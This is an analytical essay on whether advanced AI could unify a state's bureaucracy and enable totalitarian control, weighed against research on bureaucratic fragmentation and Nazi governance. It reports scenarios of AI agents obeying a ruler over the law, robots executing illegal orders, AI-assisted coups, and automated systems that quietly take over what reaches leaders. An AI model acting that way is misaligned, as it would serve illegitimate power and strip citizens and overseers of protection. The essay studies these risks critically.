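# Could advanced AI let a state act as one and control society from the centre?

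## The claim and the terms it depends on

A government consists of ministries, agencies, police forces, courts and armies, and the people at its head do almost none of its work themselves. They depend on a bureaucracy, a permanent body of appointed officials who hold ranked posts, follow written rules and keep records of their work. *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, by the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025), puts the executive branch of the United States at nearly 3 million employees in 400 agencies. The centre, meaning the ruler or small leadership in whose name they act, is aware of only a fraction of what they know and do. Fragmentation means that units of the same government hold different information, have different goals, and can delay an order or quietly drop it.

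Since about 2023, several writers on AI have argued that AI systems could end fragmentation within the state, and that a unified state could control its society far more completely than states do now. Older research on how governments work gives reasons to doubt this.

### Delegation and its troubles

Delegating means giving someone a task and some choice about how to do it. This creates what economists and political scientists call the principal-agent problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) sets out the usual model, in which a principal, such as a minister or the public, gives work to an agent whose actions affect the outcome. The principal cannot watch those actions and so has to judge the agent by results. If a minister orders safety inspections in every factory, for example, the minister might receive only a count of completed forms. An inspector who dislikes quarrels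 with factory owners can complete the form without inspecting the factory, and the minister cannot tell this from the count.

The problem arises only when the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see what the agent does. A minister would not need to watch an inspector who shared all the minister's aims, and an inspector whom the minister watched all day could not shirk. Officials can also fail to do what a leader wants when neither condition holds. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Department of Justice, points out that officials resist and misread directives, but that they may also simply not know what the president wants. Harry Truman expected that his successor Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the White House and find that nothing happened.

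### What AI is supposed to change

The argument that AI could unify the state starts from two points. Software can read every message and file an agency produces, so the principal can see what the agency's staff do. If the staff are also software, they might have no aims except those the principal gave them.

In its strongest form, the claim is that a state could replace its officials, and in time its soldiers, with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents would be copies of one model or a few, all aligned to the state (trained to pursue its aims) and working from the same records. Anything a tax office learned would be available to the border police a moment later. An order from the top would reach every agent at once and be understood as the centre meant it, and nobody would leak it, delay it until it lapsed or resign over it.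 The agents could also apply the centre's wishes to questions the ruler never had time to consider, so the centre could steer even the most obscure parts of the government. Such a government could then direct whatever it touches, including work, schooling, worship and family life.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave an early version of the claim in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They argued that AI would let a totalitarian government gather and act on far more information than before, so an ever smaller group could control a population without enlisting millions of willing functionaries. Such rule used to need many people. Barak (2026), an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, recalls in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that one percent of East Germany's population informed for the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. Hendrycks and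 colleagues added that an AI-run regime might last, because such regimes have often fallen when the dictator died, and AI systems would be hard to kill. In their account, well-meaning governments could bring this about by increasing surveillance and keeping AI in a few trusted hands for fear of AI-assisted terrorism. The discussion takes up a few paragraphs of a long survey and does not explain how the small group would agree among itself. The survey also has a chapter on people losing control of AI altogether, in which case the rulers would lose control too.

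O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter make a recent version of the claim in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026). They argue that a president today oversees a sprawling bureaucracy of people with their own motives, but would command a "coordinated swarm of loyal robotic bureaucrats" if obedient AI agents replaced those people. Part of their reasoning is that human skill is spread across millions of people, whereas a government can bring data centres and the files that make up an AI model under one authority. They present the growth of executive power as a hypothesis and list many open research questions about it.

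These writers differ over how capable the AI would have to be. Rozenshtein holds that today's tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize a state, assumes robots that can stand in for soldiers and AI systems that surpass top human experts. In May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that the most advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

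*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Allison (1968), is a classic statement of the opposing view. Allison noted that most people explain a government's behaviour as if the government were one person, with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of where each option leads. He thought this was useful as shorthand but did not describe governments well. He compared foreign policy to a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves on a screen and assumes that one player is making them. The same moves might come from several players who share the pieces and bargain over each turn, or from separate teams that each move their own pieces according to routine. He concluded that leaders can disturb what large organisations do but cannot substantially control it.

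The claim about AI is, in effect, that Allison's shorthand would come true. Whether it could depends on why governments are fragmented. If the cause is that officials are human, with careers, loyalties and limited working hours, then replacing them with AI would remove it. Allison named some causes of this kind, including recruitment and promotion. But he also attributed fragmentation to the work itself. A government has to divide up diplomacy, taxes and defence to handle them, and whoever is responsible for part of the work gains some power. This division could remain even after AI replaced the officials.

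### Aligned to what?

"Aligned to the state" is ambiguous because a state is a body of law, a set of institutions and, in practice, whoever rules, and staff who serve one of these may have to defy another.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents, including those in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within legal bounds, and it calls agents without that limit "AI henchmen". A workforce of law-following agents could be uniform and still refuse a ruler's illegal orders in every office. If AI staff were instead aligned to their own institutions, a navy's AI staff would pursue the navy's interests and go on competing with the other services for money. The strong claim therefore needs singular loyalty, a disposition to obey one person or a small group ahead of the law and everyone else.

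A state can end up with singular loyalty without anyone openly choosing it. Forethought describes a hypothetical military that, in a hurry to match a rival, buys robots to replace soldiers. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out an illegal order. It is easy to imagine developers making this omission.

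Forethought does not expect AI systems to be completely obedient to leaders by default, because systems in the army and the civil service will attract scrutiny and pressure to build in legal limits. It worries that leaders will push hard enough to get obedient systems anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues, by contrast, expect obedience unless legislation requires otherwise. The two views are closer than they appear, because in both the outcome depends on whether anyone outside the leadership insists on legal limits.

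Alignment to the law might also protect less than it appears to. Barak imagines a tax authority with an AI workforce, whose heads order investigations of their political enemies by giving each agent a name and an instruction that looks lawful. A human auditor who reads the news after work may notice whose names keep coming up, but an AI agent that exists only for one task has no such chance. This example is in tension with the strong claim, though, because agents that shared all of the government's information could see the pattern. To prevent that, the leadership would have to withhold information from its own staff, which would bring back a little of the fragmentation that AI was supposed to end.

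### Scope and unity

Rozenshtein's lecture describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the American presidency. Attacks that use AI give presidents grounds for emergency powers, which courts seldom question. Automated surveillance lets the government enforce every law against everyone instead of picking its cases. Machine-written messages can flood public debate. Military and intelligence systems operate in secret and too fast for Congress to follow. These four, he says, expand what a president can do. Fifth, AI that has learned the president's preferences applies them throughout the executive branch, which tightens the president's control over how its work is done. He links this to the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the president must control all executive power because the Constitution vests it in "a President". In his view, the real obstacle to such control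 was always practical.

He distinguishes a government's scope, which is how much it can do, from its unity, which is how fully the centre decides what it does. People tend to confuse the two.

A state can gain new capabilities without its leader gaining more control over it. In one of Rozenshtein's illustrations, a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the American power grid at 3:47 in the morning. The Pentagon's AI detects the probe, picks a counterattack from options that officials approved in advance, and takes down foreign air defences within three minutes. The president learns of it at breakfast. Rozenshtein uses the story to show how Congress loses its say, but the president loses her say too. The state has done something it could not have done before, and the centre was less involved than it would be in an ordinary military order. Conversely, a government's every ruling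 on wetlands or organic labels could follow the leader's wishes exactly, while the government still lacked the money, legal powers or police to do much to anybody.

Evidence about scope is therefore weak evidence about unity, and vice versa. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using the Pentagon's video-analysis program now do work that once took 2,000, and that one face-recognition company holds more than 60 billion images. Both figures concern scope, and they bear on unity only because a leader can command 20 people more easily than 2,000. Rozenshtein is probably right that scope and unity reinforce each other once a state has both, since a president with full control could use an emergency power through every agency at once. That is a reason to worry about the combination, but it does little to show how likely the combination is.

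An authoritarian regime mainly suppresses rivals. It jails opponents and censors newspapers, but it may leave people's farms, churches and marriages alone so long as they stay out of politics. A totalitarian regime tries to direct all of social life. To succeed, it would need both very large scope and very high unity, whereas an authoritarian ruler can rule with modest amounts of each in the right places.

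### The chain of conditions

Taken apart, the strong claim requires six things to be true:

1. The centre can know enough about the society and about its own government.
2. The government can join the records that separate agencies keep.
3. AI staff obey where officials would not.
4. The units act together, so that their actions do not undo one another.
5. Someone stays in command of the whole.
6. The unity of the government carries over into control of society.

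A state fails differently depending on whether it lacks knowledge, connected records or obedience. If the centre knows too little but its staff obey perfectly, its mistakes spread evenly across the country, because no local official adjusts a foolish order. If agencies keep separate records, each may understand its own field well, but nobody can combine what they know. If officials don't obey, the centre is well informed but its orders are not carried out, as Truman expected would happen to Eisenhower.

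Joint action can fail even when the knowledge is good. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation of a fraud-detection model in a tax department. The model identified sham firms, and inspections confirmed that they did not exist. But the department had no clear process for acting on the model's warnings, and it followed up late and inconsistently. The case shows that better information does not lead to action by itself. It does not show that AI staff would stall in the same way, because human officials ran the department.

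If nobody stays in command, the government is unified but has no real ruler. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how this could happen while a leader is still formally in office. Control passes to whatever decides which reports reach the leader, what context comes with them and how the draft decision is worded. Its example is an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove the debts wrong. According to the paper, the cabinet heard so little about the distress this caused that the policy continued until a Royal Commission examined it. The paper adds that complaints would have ended a manual system much sooner, which is plausible but impossible to check.

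Even if AI lets a government act as one, it could either strengthen or weaken that government's control over society. States have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this dependence pushed states to be responsive. AI that does the work would weaken that dependence. But citizens, firms and criminals would have AI too. Bullock and colleagues expect some of them to use it to create false identities and make their finances impenetrable. They also think the volume of activity by billions of private AI agents could make society harder for a state to understand.

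The strong claim needs all six conditions to hold, so it is less likely than the least likely of them. If each had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the claim would have about a one-in-four chance (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The conditions are not independent. An advance that made AI staff more reliable would probably also help with joining records, so the later conditions may be more likely, given the earlier ones, than they look in isolation.

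Most of the conditions can also be met in part, and one kind of rule can then exist without the other. The tax investigations Barak describes need only one compliant agency. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening. A ruler with loyal AI in the army, the police and the tax office could be very hard to remove, even if the ministry of agriculture still didn't follow its minister's orders.

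## Why governments seldom act as one

Officials fail to act as one for three reasons. They can read, remember and check only so much. They want different things, whether for themselves or for the work they are responsible for. And in many governments, power was deliberately divided among them so that nobody could use all of it at once. AI could make up for limited attention by reading faster than people can. Conflicts of interest would go away only if the software that replaced officials had no aims of its own and picked up none from the office it served. Changing the staff would not end the division of power, which would last until someone with the authority to end it chose to do so.

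### Orders that fade on the way down

A minister rarely speaks to the people who carry out the ministry's work. An order goes to a deputy, then to department heads, and eventually to provincial offices, and reports come back up the same way. The economist Gordon Tullock, who spent nine years in the American foreign service, called the distortion of messages along such a chain "whispering down the lane". An essay on the economics website Econlib quotes his view that errors increase exponentially with the number of people in the chain and that complicated messages are distorted more.

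The psychologist Frederic Bartlett tested this in the 1920s and 1930s by having people retell a passage one after another. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions could turn into their opposites. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Bartlett also had 18 people each copy the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat.

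Officials, unlike Bartlett's participants, often have reason to mislead. Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials slant the reports they send upwards, so the people at the top get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Officials also interpret the orders they receive to suit themselves, their section or a policy they care about. He thought that with enough levels, most of what junior officials do might have nothing to do with the leadership's aims. Stockfisch, in a RAND report on American defence management, argued that the quality of the department's reports would not improve until it recognised that this quality depends on what people gain by producing them.

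Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, expressed this loss as a formula. If each subordinate carries out the same fraction α of their superior's intentions, and the organisation has n levels including the top one, then the fraction of the leader's intentions that survives to the bottom is αⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose every manager supervises ten people and there are six levels below the minister. The lowest level then has a million people, which is the right order of magnitude for a national government. If each level carries out 90% of what it is told, the lowest level carries out 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of what the minister wanted. At 99% per level, it would carry out about 94%.

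One remedy is fewer levels. If each manager supervised 32 people, four levels below the minister would be enough to reach a million workers, and 0.9⁴ is about 66%. But each manager would have less than a third as much time for each subordinate, so α would probably fall. If it fell below about 85%, the flatter organisation would do worse than the tall one.

Williamson also described how expansion weakens a leader's control even when no message is garbled. A leader who is already fully occupied can take on a new department only by paying less attention to the old ones, and so receives less detailed information about each part and gives it less detailed instructions. Williamson stressed that leaders would lose control even if all subordinates fully shared their superiors' aims, and would lose it faster if they did not.

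The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors. The economists Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that good monitoring could stop errors from building up, in which case an organisation could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true of a message passed along once, but a minister who doubts a report can send for the original, and a manager who sees that an order went wrong can give it again. Downs himself noted that leaders keep duplicate channels and ways round the middle levels, which look wasteful but let them check for distortion. Tullock recommended reviewing subordinates' work at random and without warning. Because the formula leaves out such corrections and the 90% is only an assumption, the 53% shows how quickly small losses can compound, not how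 much control any real government has.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go much further than Williamson. In their computer simulation, communication gets worse over time until the people in charge know too little to work out what is wrong, so they cannot fix it. They conjecture that every organisation eventually reaches this point, even in a completely stable environment. This seems too strong, or at least hard to reconcile with how old some organisations are. Downs counted the Roman Catholic Church as a bureaucracy and observed that bureaus, once established, rarely die. Perhaps some survive without anyone controlling them, but the simulation can't be used to estimate how many.

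Autocrats may be especially likely to be misinformed, because subordinates who fear their superior have more reason to send pleasant reports. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whose remark prompted Williamson's work, said that the leaders of large and authoritarian organisations were the most likely to end up "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

Leaders lose control down a hierarchy mainly because human capacity is limited, and conflicting interests make the loss worse. AI can help most with limited capacity. A computer can pass a message to a million recipients without altering a word, and a minister with the right software could search the lowest-level records directly instead of going through the levels between. The harder problem is that orders are usually incomplete, and copying them exactly does not add the missing detail. People at each level add it from what they know of local conditions,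 turning "Make the factories safer" into a list of machines, dates and penalties. As Friedrich Hayek stressed, nobody has written down much of that local knowledge.

### Programmes that need many agreements

Many policies involve several organisations, so no single chain of command covers them. The best-known study of the consequences is *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published 1973). It describes an attempt by a federal agency, the Economic Development Administration, to create permanent jobs for minorities in Oakland, California, in the 1960s. The agency planned to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and expected a company that leased them to expand and hire minority workers. According to *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), the money was available, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing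 had happened.

People had to give approvals and then keep to their agreements, and each of these steps took time or went slightly wrong. Pressman and Wildavsky found nobody to blame for this. Participants who supported the programme had other projects they cared about more, or had to wait for somebody who didn't share their urgency. The two political scientists listed 30 points at which the programme needed a decision, counted how many participants had to agree at each, and arrived at a total of 70 clearances.

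If the 70 clearances are independent of one another and each has a 99% chance of being given, the programme has slightly less than an even chance of getting them all (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49). If each has a 95% chance, the programme's chance falls to about 3%. Even when all the participants agree, the programme needs about four years if they give their clearances one after another and take three weeks over each.

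This calculation became famous, but governments do manage to carry out programmes. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the result depends on the model's assumptions, that nobody had any empirical basis for the probabilities, and that the model fits only one special kind of programme. Clearances are often not independent. Once the mayor and the port have agreed, others may join because they expect the project to go ahead, and a skilled organiser can get the most influential participants to agree first. Officials can also settle many clearances in one negotiation. If they settled all 70 in seven negotiations, each with a 95% chance of success, the programme's chance of success would rise from 3% to about 70%.

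Most importantly, people whose proposal is refused can change it and ask again. The table compares the original calculation with one in which everyone who refuses is asked a second time, with the same chance of agreeing as the first time.

| Chance of agreement at each hearing | All 70 agree, one hearing each | All 70 agree, a second hearing after any refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% |
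| 90% | less than 0.1% | 49% |

With a single retry, a programme that would almost certainly have failed will probably succeed. The retry column somewhat overstates the chance of success, because an official who refuses in order to protect a budget will probably refuse again next month. Persistence works best on people who were busy, confused or mildly doubtful. But the comparison shows that we can learn little about governments in general from the original figure. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the Oakland story after the fact.

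Even allowing for the criticism, each extra participant adds delay and a chance of refusal, and someone has to spend effort on every retry and every bundle. Tullock thought that some tasks need closer coordination than any hierarchy large enough to do them could achieve, and that governments should not set up organisations that need perfect coordination to succeed.

In a case like Oakland, files wait mostly because the people who must read them are busy, and AI staff could probably clear such a queue in hours. Firm refusals come from conflicting interests. The clearances are often deliberate. When a legislature requires an audit, a safety review or a local vote before the government spends money, it chooses to give somebody the power to block the spending. Even if AI systems did all of the reviewing, a government could still need 70 signatures.

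### Ministries that bargain

Allison used a chess game with several hidden players to illustrate the fragmented state. He offered two models to replace the idea that a government acts like one person. Both draw on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba.

In his organisational model, a government is a collection of large organisations that each work by routine, and leaders can choose only from the options those routines supply. When President Kennedy's advisers asked about a limited air strike on the missiles, the Air Force had a plan ready for a massive attack, and its commanders would not promise that a smaller one would destroy everything. Soviet organisations followed their routines too. Moscow shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but the construction crews then built the sites without camouflage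 and in the same layout as at home, so American analysts recognised them from the air. This would be baffling if a single mind had planned the operation, but it makes sense if one organisation handled the secrecy and another built missile sites the way it always had.

His model of bureaucratic politics treats a decision as the result of bargaining among senior officials. Each official's job shapes what they notice, worry about and ask for. They compromise, trade favours and form coalitions, so the outcome may be one that none of them originally proposed. On this account, Kennedy's naval blockade won because a group including his brother and the secretary of defence came to support it, while the military chiefs wanted to attack.

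Downs explained why such officials disagree even when they are honest. Some care mainly about promotion and others about a quiet life, but many are what he called advocates, who judge proposals fairly within their own organisation but take its side against everyone else. Bureaus also defend the policy areas they see as their own. Because their work overlaps, the boundaries are never clear, and one bureau's decision can upset another's plans. Downs thought the resulting quarrels were often rational, though they look like vanity. In October 1962, a flight over Cuba that might have found the missiles earlier was delayed for about ten days, partly because the CIA and the Air Force disputed whose pilots should fly it. Bureaus that want to avoid a fight may ignore each other, which is no better for coordination.

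Even a one-party dictatorship can have trouble acting as one. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how the country made its energy policy and found that authority below the very top was divided among ministries and provinces. A ministry and a province had the same rank, so neither could give the other a binding order, and most large projects needed a consensus that took years to build. Their account became known as fragmented authoritarianism.

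Chinese officials disagreed for years over the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze. Water engineers wanted it for flood control, while electricity officials preferred smaller dams that would produce power sooner. Provinces downstream would gain protection from floods, but Sichuan, upstream, would lose land and have to resettle people. The central government approved a version in principle in 1984. The city of Chongqing then asked for a higher water level so that large ships could reach its port, and in 1986 the leadership ordered a new round of studies. The national legislature did not approve the dam until 1992, and about a third of its delegates voted against it or abstained, which was highly unusual for a body that normally approves whatever the leadership proposes.

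In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009), Andrew Mertha argued that the bargaining had opened up to people the earlier account left out, including journalists, campaigners and officials from minor agencies. They used the gaps between official bodies to make themselves heard. For example, in 2003 the authorities in Sichuan dropped plans for a dam near the ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan after local heritage officials opposed it and the press backed them. So fragmentation within a state can give people outside it some influence, even without competitive elections.

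Both studies describe China before Xi Jinping became its leader in 2012. He has since moved many decisions into party commissions, several of which he chairs, and a similar study today might find less bargaining. In the Three Gorges case, the centre spent years failing to get its own ministries and provinces to agree, but it still built the dam, despite objections that might have stopped the project in a country with independent courts.

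Officials bargain because their interests conflict, and many of those interests belong more to the post than to the person who holds it. A new minister of transport, for example, soon argues for roads. Replacing the staff of every ministry with AI would remove ambition and the hope of promotion, but systems aligned to their own ministries, like the navy's AI staff imagined earlier, might continue the same disputes. Governments rely on routines partly because people can't plan every operation afresh. AI might be able to, so a president who asked for a smaller air strike might get a plan for one the same afternoon.

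### Governments divided on purpose

The American constitution separates the legislature, the executive and the courts so that each can obstruct the others. James Madison defended the arrangement in *The Federalist* in 1788 with the phrase "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He assumed that officials would want more power, so he set them against each other instead of relying on their virtue.

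Such divisions can hold even when a president thinks the country's safety is at stake. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The executive branch acted as one, carrying out the order without confusion or delay, but the mills' owners sued. In June the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no such power, and he returned the mills.

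Federalism also divides power by territory. In 1997 the Supreme Court held, in *Printz v. United States*, that Congress could not compel local police officers to run background checks on handgun buyers. The federal government may enforce federal law with its own staff, but it can't force state staff to do it. AI could weaken this limit without any change in the law. A central government that lacks staff has to ask the states for help, but one with a large AI workforce might not need to, and the states would then lose some of the practical power the rule gives them.

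Rulers with no constitution to restrain them also divide their governments, but they do it to stay alive. An army strong enough to defeat a rebellion can also remove the ruler, so many rulers use counterbalancing, which means they set rival agencies against each other so that none can overthrow them. Saudi Arabia, for example, long kept a National Guard, recruited from tribes loyal to the royal family, under a different command from the regular army. Hitler and Stalin also kept security services with overlapping duties. Rivalry also appeals to rulers because, as Downs observed, unrestrained conflict at one level of a hierarchy moves power to the level above. Agencies that can't agree have to bring their disputes to the ruler.

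In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), which draws mainly on Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, Sheena Greitens argues that a new dictator has to choose between preparing for a coup and preparing for a popular uprising. The safest arrangement against a coup is several competing security services, staffed from a narrow group that the ruler trusts. A single service with members from all parts of society works better against an uprising, because it shares what it learns and has informants in more places. A ruler who fears his own generals most will divide his security services and know less about the population as a result.

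Greitens also found that regimes with divided security services tend to be more violent. Services that know little about who opposes the regime arrest and kill more widely, and rival services may compete to look tough. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek coordinated his competing agencies more tightly in the 1950s, and in her account repression became less deadly as intelligence improved. With so few countries to compare, other explanations are hard to rule out. For example, Taiwan's government was also becoming more secure in those years and had less reason to kill. But the underlying trade-off is plausible, and it means that some dictators choose to be poorly informed.

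These divisions are deliberate, and better technology doesn't remove the reasons for them. A dictator who was sure that AI soldiers would never join a coup could merge the services and gain both safety and information. A dictator who was unsure, or who distrusted the engineers maintaining the soldiers, would still have the old motive to keep two separate AI forces from different suppliers. In a constitutional government, the divisions instead protect citizens from the centre, and the centre would benefit from removing them.

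### When governments do act together

Governments function better than this literature might suggest. Scholars write books such as *Implementation* about programmes that collapse in interesting ways, not about routine successes such as the American pension agency paying tens of millions of people the correct amount in a month. In *Public Policy Failure*, Andrews (2018) examines the common claim that policies fail "often", asking how often they fail and what counts as failure. The answer to the first question depends largely on the second, since a programme that finishes its terminal four years late and creates half the promised jobs could count as either a failure or a success.

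The political scientist Stephen Krasner made a similar complaint about Allison's models in 1972. He pointed out that the president chooses most of the people who bargain, decides which of them to listen to, and can overrule them on any matter he cares about enough. The missile crisis supports him to some extent, since the military chiefs wanted to attack Cuba and Kennedy refused. On this view, agencies often look independent because the president does not care enough about the matter to overrule them. A leader can get his way on a few questions but lacks the time to do so on thousands. The limit would then be his capacity, which AI might expand.

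The clearest cases of united action come from wars. In January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct American industry. Within weeks, factories stopped making cars for civilians. In 1944 American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft, roughly five times as many as in 1941. The government drafted millions of men, rationed food and petrol, and controlled prices at the same time, even though the country was a federal democracy with separate branches of government.

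Even so, the quarrels went on. In 1942, economists at the Board calculated that the army and navy had ordered more than the economy could produce. The general in charge of army supply was furious, and the services took months to cut their plans. In May 1943 Roosevelt put another agency, the Office of War Mobilization, above the Board to settle such disputes. Downs later proposed, as a law, that attempts to control one complex organisation tend to create another.

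The same government can move from disorder to unity within weeks. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness, and the mayor later said on television that he had needed permission from above to release information. On 23 January the central government closed off the city of 11 million people. It then sent more than 42,000 medical workers to the surrounding province and required provinces elsewhere to help particular cities there. Bad news had been slow to reach the leadership, as Tullock and Downs would have expected, but once the leadership decided to act, it got orders and resources to the province very quickly.

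In both emergencies, all three kinds of obstacle weakened at once. Most officials wanted the same thing, so they had less to bargain over. Legislatures and courts allowed measures they would normally have resisted. Leaders could concentrate their limited attention on the one aim that came before everything else, while other aims suffered. Americans could not buy a new car for more than three years, and in Wuhan people with other illnesses struggled to get treatment. When a government has a clear priority, it can settle a dispute between two ministries by making one of them wait. A government that tried to direct work, schooling, worship and family life together could not settle disputes this way, because its ministries would be arguing about which aim should come first.

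## How united the totalitarian states were

Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union under Stalin are the standard examples of totalitarian states. Few historians who have studied the files of both governments would now accept the popular picture that everyone in government carried out one man's will, though they disagree about much else.

### The totalitarian model

Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski gave the best-known definition of totalitarianism in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956). They listed six traits: an official ideology that covers all of life, a single mass party usually led by one man, terror carried out by a secret police, a near-complete monopoly of mass communication, a near-complete monopoly of weapons, and central direction of the economy. They thought several of these depended on modern technology, so no earlier tyranny could have had all six.

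Most of the list concerns how much a regime controls. A regime can own every newspaper and every rifle while its propaganda ministry and its army work against each other. Central direction of the economy comes closest to unity, but Soviet planners had great trouble achieving it. Friedrich and Brzezinski themselves acknowledged that families, churches and armies remained partly separate. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, accepts that the Nazi and Soviet regimes both made total claims on society, but objects that the concept of totalitarianism describes them without explaining anything and compares little more than their machinery of rule.

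Hannah Arendt described the Nazi state as disorderly in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). The Nazis kept the old state offices, set up party offices beside them, and then added more party offices. Germans lived under the civil service, the party, its stormtroopers and the SS (the party's elite guard, which took over the police), and nobody told them whose orders came first. Power moved from one office to another without announcement. In one of her examples, the Nazis founded an institute in Munich to study the "Jewish question" and later a second in Frankfurt, which was supposed to receive libraries looted from Jews across Europe. The most valuable collections went to the secret police in Berlin instead, but both institutes stayed open.

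Arendt thought this disorder made the leader stronger. A fixed chain of command gives each rank some secure authority, which limits the leader. If nobody's authority is secure, everyone has to keep watching the leader. On her account, a government can be badly divided and still depend completely on one man.

### Rival agencies in Nazi Germany

Franz Neumann, a lawyer who had fled Germany, argued in *Behemoth* (1942) that the country hardly had a state any more. In his account, the party, the army, the civil service and big industry ruled it, each making its own rules, and Hitler announced the bargains they reached. Neumann wrote without access to the government's files. Historians who later worked with those files, such as Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen, found still more competing agencies. Mommsen called Hitler a weak dictator in some respects.

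Kershaw's account of how Hitler worked makes this more plausible. Hitler wrote only one major policy paper between 1933 and 1945, a 1936 memorandum on the economy, and at first he gave it to two people, neither of them the economics minister. His cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938. That October, the official who linked him to the ministries had to beg for an appointment because urgent business had been piling up since early September. A former adjutant recalled that Hitler disliked studying documents and believed many things would sort themselves out if he left them alone.

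Yet this government pursued Hitler's main aims with growing violence. Kershaw explains how with a phrase from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a food ministry official. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he wanted from above, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. Hitler set broad goals, such as removing the Jews from Germany. Officials and party bosses then proposed measures they thought he would like, and those who guessed well gained power and promotion. This gave their rivals a reason to propose something more extreme, and by 1938 no court or cabinet could still stop them.

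People could take part in Nazi persecution without sharing the regime's goal. A shopkeeper might question a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry to ruin him, and neighbours settled quarrels by denouncing each other to the secret police. In principal-agent terms, the agents' aims differed from Hitler's, but they could achieve them by serving his.

Kershaw disagrees that Hitler planned the disorder, and finds no systematic policy of divide and rule. Hitler preferred to let rivals fight until one won. Because he had to look infallible, it was also risky for him to take sides early.

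German policy in occupied Poland is a good example. Germany annexed the west of the country in 1939, and Hitler told the party bosses there only that he expected them to report, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. He didn't define "German". Arthur Greiser, who ran the province of the Warthegau, insisted on strict racial screening. Albert Forster, in neighbouring West Prussia, put whole communities on the register of ethnic Germans with few checks. Heinrich Himmler, who headed the SS and was responsible for racial policy, sided with Greiser, but his complaints did little to change what Forster did. Forster's province was much smaller than Greiser's but ended up with about twice as many people on the register. The same Polish family might therefore have been classed as German on one side of the provincial border and liable to deportation on the other.

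Greiser and Himmler also wanted to deport Poles and Jews eastwards into the part of occupied Poland that Hans Frank governed. Frank objected that he couldn't feed or house them. Hermann Göring, who ran the war economy, wanted to keep the workers, and in March 1940 he banned further transports that Frank had not approved. So four of the most powerful men in the regime were pursuing incompatible policies towards the same people.

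Their quarrels saved few lives. Greiser recommended that Himmler have 100,000 Jews in the Warthegau killed, and the genocide there began with those killings. In May 1942 he also proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had tuberculosis. Other officials objected that this would be hard to keep secret and might cause unrest, and they wanted to consult Hitler. Greiser replied that there was no need, since Hitler had told him to deal with the Jews as he saw fit, and he treated that permission as covering Poles too.

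Other historians, including Karl Dietrich Bracher and Klaus Hildebrand, stress that Hitler made the most important decisions himself. He chose to send troops into the Rhineland in 1936, to invade Poland in 1939 and to attack the Soviet Union in 1941. The rivals competed for his approval because nothing important was safe without it. The programme to kill disabled people also supports this reading. Hitler refused to issue a law or decree for it, but authorised it in a few lines signed on his private notepaper. By mid-1941 it had killed more than 70,000 people.

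Kershaw concedes much of this. He finds it hard to name anyone who could have restrained Hitler after February 1938, and he notes that Hitler intervened in military matters every day from the middle of the war. He also cites a 1989 study by Dieter Rebentisch, which found that Hitler involved himself in civilian government far more than historians had thought. But Hitler usually intervened there because a favoured visitor had told him one side of a story.

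The evidence does not always settle who took the initiative. *Hopping in His Matchbox*, an essay in the London Review of Books, cites the murder of the stormtroopers' leaders in 1934 as a case where Hitler decided quickly and stuck to his decision. Kershaw says Hitler agreed to it late and reluctantly, after Himmler and Göring had prepared the way.

The two readings are largely compatible. Nobody could stop Hitler from doing what he was determined to do, but other people initiated most of what his government did. Krasner argues that American presidents prevail on the few matters they care about, and the same applies to Hitler in an extreme form.

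### Stalin and his ministries

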